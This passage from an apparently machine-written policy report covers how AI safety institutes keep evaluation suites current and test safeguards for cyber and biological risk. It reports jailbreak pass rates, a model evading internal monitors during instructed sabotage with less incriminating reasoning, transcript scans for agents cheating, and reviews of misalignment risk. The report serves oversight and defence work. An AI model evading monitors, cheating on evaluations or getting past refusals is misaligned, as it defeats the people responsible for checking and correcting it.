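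These scores are harder to interpret than a pass rate. Finding 12 flaws in a neglected program may take less skill than finding one in a web browser. Once the maintainers fix the flaws, the next model is tested on a changed version of the program. An institute could instead set models against each other as attacker and defender and rate them like chess players. Such ratings have no ceiling either, but they measure only relative strength. If every model improved equally, the ratings would stay the same while the danger to an ordinary company grew.

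Even a scale with no maximum needs tasks hard enough to measure the most capable models. METR's time horizon has no upper limit, but *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks.

### Raising the difficulty until the model fails

In July 2026 the US Energy Department's cybersecurity office, CESER, and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory introduced Stormbreaker, a testbed for AI in power systems and industrial equipment. CESER (2026) describes two methods. In "limit discovery", testers make a scenario steadily harder until the model fails. In "configuration transfer", they vary one or more parts of the set-up, such as the tools or the instructions, and measure the effect.

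For example, testers might ask an agent to take control of an unprotected substation controller, then repeat the test while adding defences one at a time: a password, a barrier between networks and a monitoring system. The results would show which defence stopped the agent. A grid operator can use that more easily than a percentage score.

One failure doesn't establish a model's limit, because the model may have failed by bad luck. Hearing tests handle a similar problem by making the sound quieter after the patient hears it and louder after the patient misses it. An institute can likewise raise the difficulty after each success and lower it after each failure. Most attempts are then near the difficulty at which the model succeeds half the time, where each attempt is most informative.

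This method makes models harder to compare. One may fail when testers add monitoring and another when they add unfamiliar software, and these results don't show which is more capable overall. CESER accepts that a fixed set of challenges is useful for like-for-like comparisons. An institute can keep some of that benefit by fixing the order of the levels in advance. It still has to build the hardest level, and once a model passes that level, the test again can't measure further improvement.

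### Tasks written with AI help

Institutes already use AI to make parts of tests. CAISI had language models write the files for its imitation office software, and UK AISI had them simulate websites. They could also have a model draft whole tasks. Drafting would then take little effort, and most of the work would be checking the tasks.

Suppose a model drafts 200 tasks and 10% of them are faulty. If reviewers catch 80% of the faults, the institute keeps 184 tasks, four of which are faulty. A strong model that solves 95% of the 180 sound tasks fails nine of them, plus the four it can't solve. Nearly a third of its failures would then come from the test and not from the model. (These figures are illustrative.)

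A model can start from an answer and write a task that it couldn't solve itself. For example, it can plant a flaw in a large program and record where the flaw is, which is often much easier than finding it. Software can then confirm that the flaw has the intended effect. But planted flaws may not resemble the mistakes that programmers make, and a model may do unusually well on tasks that another version of itself wrote. The institute should therefore use models from several developers to write tasks, and check whether any model scores higher on tasks written by its own developer's models.

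Generating a whole network is harder. Ghanem said in 2025 that tools that assemble ranges automatically tend to lose the connections between parts of a network. In a hand-built range, for example, a document on one machine might reveal how another part of the network works. A language model may preserve these connections better than older generators because it can write the document and design the network together. An expert should still attack the generated network before the institute relies on it.

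### Linking old tests to new ones

If an institute replaces its whole suite at once, officials can't tell whether a lower score means a weaker model or a harder test. The institute can keep scores comparable over time by running the old and new suites on the same models and including some tasks in both.

For example, METR revised its suite in January, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and updating 53. Most of the tasks it removed or changed had confusing instructions, scoring errors or easy ways to cheat. METR ran the new suite on 14 of the 33 models it had measured before. Some of the others were no longer available, and some were too old to work with the new software without major changes. For models from before 2023, METR kept the old estimates and joined them to the new trend.

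The new tasks made progress look faster. METR's estimate of the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its time horizon fell by 57% for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55% for GPT-5. If an institute published only the new trend, readers might think AI progress had accelerated, when mainly the tasks had changed. The institute should show both trends for the period they share.

METR also switched to new testing software during the revision. It ran the old tasks in both the old and new software and found that the switch accounted for only a small part of the change in scores. An institute that changes its tasks and its software without such a check can't tell which one affected the scores.

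Developers withdraw old models, so an institute should run new tests on a model while it is still available. It can also keep one or two open-weight models as permanent reference points, because nobody can withdraw the copies it has downloaded.

Tasks that appear in both suites let the institute estimate scores it never measured. Suppose an old model solves 50% of the shared tasks and a newer model solves 73%. Under the formula for saturation, the newer model is one unit more able. If the newer model solves 27% of the new tasks, those tasks are two units harder than the shared ones, and the old model would have solved about 12% of them.

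Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied this idea to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They added a slope to the formula for saturation. The slope multiplies the gap between the model's ability and the benchmark's difficulty, and it reflects how much the benchmark's tasks vary in difficulty. A program finds the abilities, difficulties and slopes that together best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks, because the method works only if enough models have taken several of the same tests.

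The researchers think their method overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, since few models have done well on them. An institute should therefore treat its first estimate of a new suite's difficulty as provisional. The method also gives each model a single ability score. But Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images, so an institute should keep separate scales for subjects such as cybersecurity and biology.

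A combined scale is hard to explain to officials. Fithian points out that Epoch AI's index, which uses this approach, can combine many benchmarks because its units have no meaning outside the index. A measure such as "tasks that take an expert a day" is much clearer, but the institute has to keep timing people on new tasks. It should record which AI tools those people used, because experts will finish sooner as their tools improve each year, which will make the scale drift.

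Small errors add up when an institute links several suites in a row. If each link has an independent error of about 10%, four links have a combined error of about 20%. Changing the statistical method can also shift results, especially near saturation. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), correcting one mistake in the calculations lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% but had less effect on those of earlier models. The institute should keep every raw result so that it can recalculate the whole series when it changes its method.

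### Saving effort for new tests

Many institutes run every task a fixed number of times, even after the result is clear. UK AISI's free program optstop avoids these extra runs. It calculates a credible interval, the range that probably contains the model's true success rate, and updates it as results arrive. It stops repeating a task, or testing a group of tasks, when the interval is narrow enough or has stopped shrinking.

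*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) tested optstop on three kinds of scoring at three levels of performance, mostly with 200 questions that a model answered ten times each. Across the nine settings, optstop would have avoided between 57% and 97% of the runs, and stopping early would have changed a score by at most 2.2 percentage points. It would have avoided fewer runs on pass-or-fail tests than on tests with a continuous score, because a pass or fail carries less information.

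Stopping early is riskiest when success is rare. If a model succeeds at an attack 1% of the time, there is about a 60% chance that 50 attempts will all fail, and an evaluator might wrongly conclude that the model can't do it. When the estimated success rate is below 1%, optstop therefore requires an interval one-fifth as wide.

The savings will be smaller for many of the tests that matter most to an institute. Pilditch used public benchmarks on subjects such as mathematics and writing, with up to 2,000 runs each, whereas UK AISI often attacks a cyber range only ten times. The method also assumes that tasks are run in random order. In simulations of pass-or-fail tests, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. An institute therefore shouldn't stop early when a result is close to a threshold.

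AISI's *Optimal stopping* suggests a cautious way to adopt the program. Evaluators first apply it to finished tests, then use it during full runs to report what it would have saved, and only then allow it to stop tests. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, by Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, also favours stopping rules over fixed-size benchmarks, because the amount of data needed depends on the purpose. For example, a rough screen needs less precision than a decision about a release.

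Hierarchical models, the statistical method behind optstop, get more information from each run by also using results on similar tasks. Suppose an AI model passes one task in all three attempts but passes similar tasks only 40% of the time. Three attempts are weak evidence of a 100% success rate. If the similar tasks count for as much as four attempts, the estimate becomes about 66%. HiBayES, another free tool from UK AISI, analyses finished evaluations this way. The method can hide real exceptions, such as a model being unusually good at one dangerous step, so evaluators should also look at the individual results.

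Reading transcripts takes much more staff time. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a transcript records an agent's instructions, its reasoning, the tools it used and what they returned. It can show that an agent failed because a tool broke, in which case the institute should repair the task. According to NIST, CAISI used language models to search transcripts for cheating because there were too many for people to read. CAISI's *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations* says that such tools help evaluators find measurement problems as agents take on longer tasks.

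UK AISI offers similar software. Its *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* describes a tool that helps evaluators find out why an agent failed. AISI has since added Transect, which helps evaluators check their interpretation against the transcript.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain a problem (invented figures). A scanner that catches 80% of the problems and wrongly flags 10% of the other transcripts gives people 135 transcripts to read and misses 10 problems. Real scanners can be less accurate. AISI reported that in the Network's joint test of agents, two AI judges disagreed with human graders about 23% and 28% of the time, and were too lenient in most languages. The institute should have people read a random sample of the unflagged transcripts too.

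### Sharing between institutes

An institute can save months by using software that others have built. UK AISI released Inspect, its program for running evaluations, in spring 2024. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests. AISI says Apollo Research gave up its own software after a three-month trial of Inspect. METR and CAISI also use Inspect. In June 2026, UK AISI added the Engineering Playbook, a guide to the other equipment an institute needs. It covers isolating agents, managing connections to developers' models, giving researchers computers and data, and hosting the largest open-weight models.

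If shared software contains a bug, several institutes can get the same wrong result and take their agreement as confirmation. Institutes should therefore occasionally repeat an important test with different software. METR did this during its move to Inspect and found that GPT-4o and o3 scored slightly better in the old program.

The July 2026 guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, helps institutes share results. It tells evaluators to check whether a test is saturated before choosing it, keep full records, and number every version of a test so that readers can trace a result to the exact version used. It also warns that automatic marking can lead evaluators to favour whatever is easy to mark. The guidance doesn't cover how to build tests, and it leaves most problems specific to testing agents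 to other documents. Those are probably the hardest parts of keeping a suite current. The Network plans to work on agents next.

Institutes disagree more about how much to publish than about software. Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible, with exceptions for material such as weapons questions, cyber datasets and ways around safeguards, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Openness lets outsiders find faulty tasks and compare results, but publishing tasks, even harmless ones, helps models learn the answers.

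As a compromise, an institute can publish the method and a few sample tasks, and share the rest only with other institutes. The shared tasks could still leak. If ten institutes hold a set of tasks and each has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 18%. For the most sensitive tests, one institute could keep the questions to itself, run them for its partners and send back only the scores.

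### A yearly plan for a small institute

A hypothetical institute has ten technical staff who each work 220 days a year, and it starts with 100 tasks and one cyber range. METR's revision updated 31% of its tasks, removed 9% and added 43%, so this institute plans to repair 30 tasks and build 40. It retires 20, a larger share than METR removed, because it also removes tasks that have become too easy. All the staff-days in the table are illustrative.

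| Work | How much | Staff-days |
|---|---|---|
| Running quick screens | 30 model versions, 2 days each | 60 |
| Running deep tests and reading transcripts | 12 models, 30 days each | 360 |
| Repairing tasks | 30 tasks, 6 days each, plus four 10-day checks of the suite | 220 |
| Building tasks | 40 tasks, 12 days each | 480 |
| Building a harder cyber range | 1 range | 300 |
| Linking old and new tests | Reference models and human timings | 140 |
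| Retiring tasks | 20 tasks, 2 days each | 40 |
| Maintaining software and security | All year | 200 |
| Open-ended exploration | One person | 220 |
| Reserve for unexpected releases | Up to 6 deep tests | 180 |
| Total | | 2,200 |

Building the suite takes 780 days, nearly twice as many as running it. Three people start the new range in January and finish it in June. The institute adds about ten tasks and retires about five each quarter, so most of the suite stays the same and the results are easier to link between quarters. At each quarterly check, staff count the tasks that the newest models solve between 20% and 80% of the time, and build more in any subject where few such tasks remain.

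Before building a test, staff write down which decision it could change, as France's institute recommends when resources are limited.

Retiring a task takes two days because someone has to store the results and decide what to do with the task. A leaked task may have no further use, but one that is too easy for the best closed models can still measure open-weight models. The institute can publish harmless retired tasks so that outsiders can check its old results.

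The plan is most likely to fail in a year with many important releases. If 24 models need deep tests instead of 12, the extra work takes 360 days, and the reserve covers only half of it. If the institute took the other 180 days from building, it would build 15 fewer of its 40 new tasks. Managers will be tempted to do this, because ministers want this month's results and nobody will notice the missing tasks until next year. Managers should instead ask a partner institute to test some of the models first, and then drop the deep tests least likely to change a decision.

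## What should be tested once a dangerous capability is confirmed?

The simplest argument that an AI model is safe is that it can't do the harmful thing, even when someone tries hard to make it. This is called an inability argument. A developer can use one in a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. In November 2024 the institute published a template for arguing that a model can't carry out cyberattacks.

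A developer that argues its model can't attack a hospital network has to show that an attacker would need certain skills, that the tests measure those skills, and that the model failed the tests despite a serious effort to get it to succeed. If the developer can show all three, it hardly matters whether the model refuses harmful requests or who the developer's customers are. Even someone who stole the model would gain little until somebody improved it.

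One genuine success refutes the argument. This doesn't mean the model will cause harm, but its safety now depends on other things, such as safeguards, limits on who can use the model, and how well the targets defend themselves. A simple formula shows how this changes the value of the next test:

Chance that an attempt causes harm = chance that the model has the ability × chance that the attacker gets to use it × chance that the target fails to stop the attack

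In the table, which uses invented figures, officials are already 95% sure that a model can carry out a certain attack.

| What officials learn next | Model has the ability | Attacker gets to use it | Target fails to stop the attack | Chance of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 95% | 20% | 50% | 9.5% |
| Another capability test confirms the ability | 99% | 20% | 50% | 9.9% |
| A safeguard test goes well | 95% | 2% | 50% | about 1% |
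| A safeguard test goes badly | 95% | 60% | 50% | about 29% |

The institute should run the safeguard test first, because it could change the estimate a great deal in either direction, while the second capability test barely changes it.

### OpenAI's "Critical" decision

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework rates a model "Critical" for cybersecurity if it can, without human help, find unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and develop working attacks on them. A model also gets this rating if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

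On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out the "Critical" level for its unreleased model, GPT-6 Astra. The inability argument had therefore failed, although no one had confirmed that the model had reached that level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security controls, restricted the model's access to networks and tools, and began monitoring everything it did as an agent, including in training.

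On 1 September OpenAI decided that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and released it two days later. In expert-led tests, the model had used previously unknown flaws to break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system.

By then, another hacking benchmark could hardly have changed the rating. The release depended on whether the safeguards were good enough, and OpenAI concluded that they were. Because OpenAI was judging its own product, this conclusion most needed an independent check.

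### Do the safeguards hold?

OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's refusals with jailbreaks, which are requests written to get past them. Astra refused 91.5% of these requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The share that got through fell by almost four-fifths, from 41% to 8.5%.

That is a large improvement, but as with hijacking, an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, the attacker would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts. Real attempts aren't independent, and the company may close the account long before the twentieth. A refusal rate for single requests doesn't show how either factor changes the attacker's chances.

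Refusals are also only one layer of protection. OpenAI uses classifiers to detect cyber misuse, and for risky accounts it looks for patterns across conversations. If a classifier caught 90% of the requests that Astra wrongly accepted, fewer than 1% would get through both layers. But this assumes the layers fail independently, and a skilled attacker would look for requests that defeat both. An institute should therefore test the layers together, on the product that customers use. It should record how much time, money and skill its testers needed, whether the developer noticed the testers, and how long the developer took to fix the problem.

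AISI published principles for evaluating safeguards in February 2025 and an example safety case based on them in May. OpenAI is working with other companies on a common scale for rating jailbreaks, which would make it easier to compare developers.

Safeguards also block legitimate work. OpenAI warned that its checks might interrupt defensive security work and even long tasks with no obvious connection to hacking. Suppose a model receives 100 malicious requests and a million legitimate ones in a day. A filter that blocks 95% of the malicious requests and 1% of the legitimate ones would stop 95 malicious requests and 10,000 legitimate ones. If an institute measured only the share of malicious requests blocked, a developer could get the best score by blocking every request.

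A safeguard can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic disclosed that it had missed an eleven-month gap in one of its classifiers, and it retroactively raised its estimate of the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Even a thorough test at launch can't rule out a gap that opens later, so an institute could send a small sample of test requests through ordinary customer accounts every week, at very little cost.

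None of these tests covers a model that acts harmfully on its own, because there is no harmful request for it to refuse. OpenAI uses automated monitors that read Astra's reasoning and actions and can stop it. But OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning contains less incriminating information than GPT-5.6 Sol's. It also found that Astra can sometimes evade the company's internal monitors when researchers tell it to carry out certain kinds of sabotage.

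AISI's Control Red Team looks for weaknesses in AI companies' internal monitors. This seems a particularly good use of a government institute, because customers and most outside researchers can't access those monitors.

### Who can use the capability?

OpenAI first gave a small group of testers access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. It planned to extend access to more defenders through a programme called Daybreak Blue. Accounts it considers higher-risk get a version that refuses a wider range of requests.

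This arrangement works only if OpenAI can tell defenders from attackers. With the company's agreement, an institute could send it a mix of genuine and invented applications and count the wrongful approvals and rejections. It could also test what happens if a criminal takes over an approved customer's account. Wrongful rejections matter too. In the spring of 2026, the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure waited weeks for access to Claude Mythos, and a small hospital would probably have more trouble getting approved.

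Limiting access to a closed model only delays the spread of its capabilities, since open-weight models catch up within months. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre expects open models to have cyber abilities comparable to Astra's during 2027, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. An institute should therefore find out whether defenders are using the delay well.

### Do defenders benefit?

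On 1 December 2026, AISI announced that two models had broken into Zero Energy, its simulated company network with no planted weakness. The NCSC published its response the same day. It called the result a significant step up in capability and told organisations that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier was probably out of date.

It advised disconnecting anything that didn't need to be on the internet and fixing flaws in the rest within hours. Organisations should plan to replace or remove internet-facing systems they can't scan, update or monitor, and until then assume that attackers may already have broken in.

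The agency warned against concluding from the test that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But it thought it possible, perhaps likely, that the latest models could break into some British corporate networks, particularly those that don't meet the government's security standards. It also thought defenders could probably detect such attacks, which helps only if they respond in time.

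Nobody was defending Zero Energy, so the result provides no evidence about detection. AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* provides a little. It describes a two-week exercise in which the institute had several models attack a copy of its own research platform. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity as a security event. A more advanced system flagged some of it, including repeated attempts to use other accounts' credentials. Whether a company can detect an attack may therefore depend heavily on which alerting system it uses.

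The exercise also showed how much defenders can gain. One model found a five-step route from an ordinary researcher's account to other people's data, using less than £150 of computing. AISI's engineers thought a routine review would probably have missed it. Model use for the whole project cost less than £1,000.

But the work took more staff time than those figures suggest. Asking a model to read the source code was the easiest method to set up and produced the most reports of serious flaws. Many of the reported flaws were minor or impossible to exploit, and only the most experienced engineers could sort the reports, so this method took the most human time. A hospital with one IT technician might get a long list of flaws and have nobody to judge which ones matter.

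National figures also point to a bottleneck in fixing flaws. *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports the November warning from Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, who said that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update and that the Linux kernel project had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Experts hadn't yet seen a matching rise in attacks that exploit such flaws. If attackers can build an attack one day after an update reveals a flaw, a hospital that takes two weeks to install the update is exposed for 13 days, however quickly the flaw was found.

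An institute could study this with an uplift trial for defenders. It would randomly assign security teams to use either a model or their normal tools, then measure how long each team took to find, fix and recover from the same problems. If the model mainly helped teams find flaws faster, governments would have good reason to fund installing updates and less reason to fund more scanning.

### Biology

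In biology, part of the inability argument still stands. Models answer expert questions better than experts do, but the largest public trial found no clear sign that mid-2025 models helped novices complete laboratory work. An institute can therefore still learn a lot from a new capability trial with human participants, much more than from another hacking benchmark. But it shouldn't wait for the result before testing safeguards. OpenAI was already strengthening its biological safeguards in June 2025, when its models were still approaching "High", the level below "Critical".

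On 26 October 2026 AISI published two studies of safeguards in this field. One was about open-weight protein models, which are AI models trained on data about proteins. Account checks can't protect these models, but developers can remove dangerous data before training to try to keep the models from acquiring dangerous capabilities.

AISI found that this filtering was effective and could target a dangerous ability without doing similar damage to useful ones. But further training might undo its effect, so the inability argument may hold for the model as released and fail for a retrained version.

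An institute should test both versions and estimate how much money and time the retraining would take. A filter would stop most people if only a well-funded laboratory could undo it, but very few if a student could do so in an afternoon.

The other study concerned managed access, in which developers give a tool only to approved users. It tested whether coding agents can re-create published biological tools from limited information. In SecureBio's similar tests, GPT-6 Astra's rebuilt models reached 83% of the original performance on average. If agents can do as well with restricted tools, developers might have to leave details out of their papers, which would make it harder for other scientists to check and build on their work.

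Ordinary programming skill weakens this safeguard, and no weapons test measures it. When coding agents improve sharply, an institute should check its biological access controls again, even if the models' biology scores haven't changed.

### When safety rests on limited ability

Some of the most important safety claims still depend on what models can't do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), who work for METR, assessed Anthropic's claim that there was a low risk of its models causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims Anthropic didn't intend. They thought this was probably right for the models of July 2026, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training.

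The reviewers did not think Anthropic's evidence came close to ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than it looked to outsiders. The review was fairly light, since they worked only from Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but didn't.

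In its misalignment section, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) first claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Among the limitations, the report notes that the models might be better at acting covertly than Anthropic believes, and that their abilities might change suddenly as they grow.

The earlier formula works here too, with the model's own inclination to do harm in place of an attacker. Suppose there is a 1% chance that a model could cause a catastrophe, a 20% chance that it would try if it could, and a 50% chance that the safeguards would fail to stop it. The overall risk is 0.1%. If its successor has a 50% chance of being capable enough and nothing else changes, the risk rises to 5%. To bring it back to 0.1%, alignment and safeguards together would have to become 50 times as effective. (All these figures are invented.)

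A developer is unlikely to manage that in the few weeks between a worrying test and a planned release. An institute should therefore start testing monitors and propensities while the inability argument still holds, so that it has time to report a weakness and the developer has time to fix it.

The argument already shows signs of weakening. Between its first and second risk reports, Anthropic raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". Its best task-based tests of automated research have also saturated, so the company is losing a way to show that its models can't do this research.

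In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more confidential information than the October review. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. When a developer and an outside reviewer disagree about whether a model has crossed a threshold, an institute should plan its safeguard tests as if the model has crossed it. If it hasn't, the tests will still be useful for the next model.

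### Should institutes keep measuring how far a capability goes?

Evaluators have good reason to keep measuring a capability after a model crosses a threshold. A threshold is a minimum, so the "Critical" level covers both a model that barely meets the definition and one that is far more dangerous. Irregular saw no successful attacks by GPT-6 Astra on fully hardened targets, and a bank or power company needs to know if a later model succeeds.

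The best evidence for this view is the Zero Energy range. OpenAI had confirmed Astra's "Critical" rating three months before AISI published the result. Constantin reported that the institute said the range supported the ratings of both Astra models, so for that purpose it further confirmed a known ability. But the NCSC still issued new national advice in response.

The range gave the NCSC useful new information. OpenAI's tests in August and September had mainly shown that Astra could find and exploit flaws in individual products. Zero Energy showed that a model could find its own way through a whole company network, at a typical cost of a few hundred dollars or less. A third benchmark of browser flaws would have been almost no help to a British company deciding what to do differently.

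Institutes should keep measuring capability, but choose tests that could change a decision about safeguards, access or defence. A cyber range with human defenders would meet that standard, because the NCSC's advice assumes that organisations can detect attacks. So would a range with cloud systems, which many companies use but Zero Energy lacked. OpenAI's results don't show what other developers' leading models can do, and AISI expects to test those too. It also makes sense to run one inexpensive test unchanged on every new model to show the trend.

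Capability tests of this kind are also risky because evaluators usually run them with the safeguards off, as they did in the 2026 incidents that Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses. Testing whether a model refuses a request is usually safer, since evaluators can judge the answer without giving the model a network to attack. If two tests are about equally likely to change a decision, an institute should choose the one it can run with the safeguards on.
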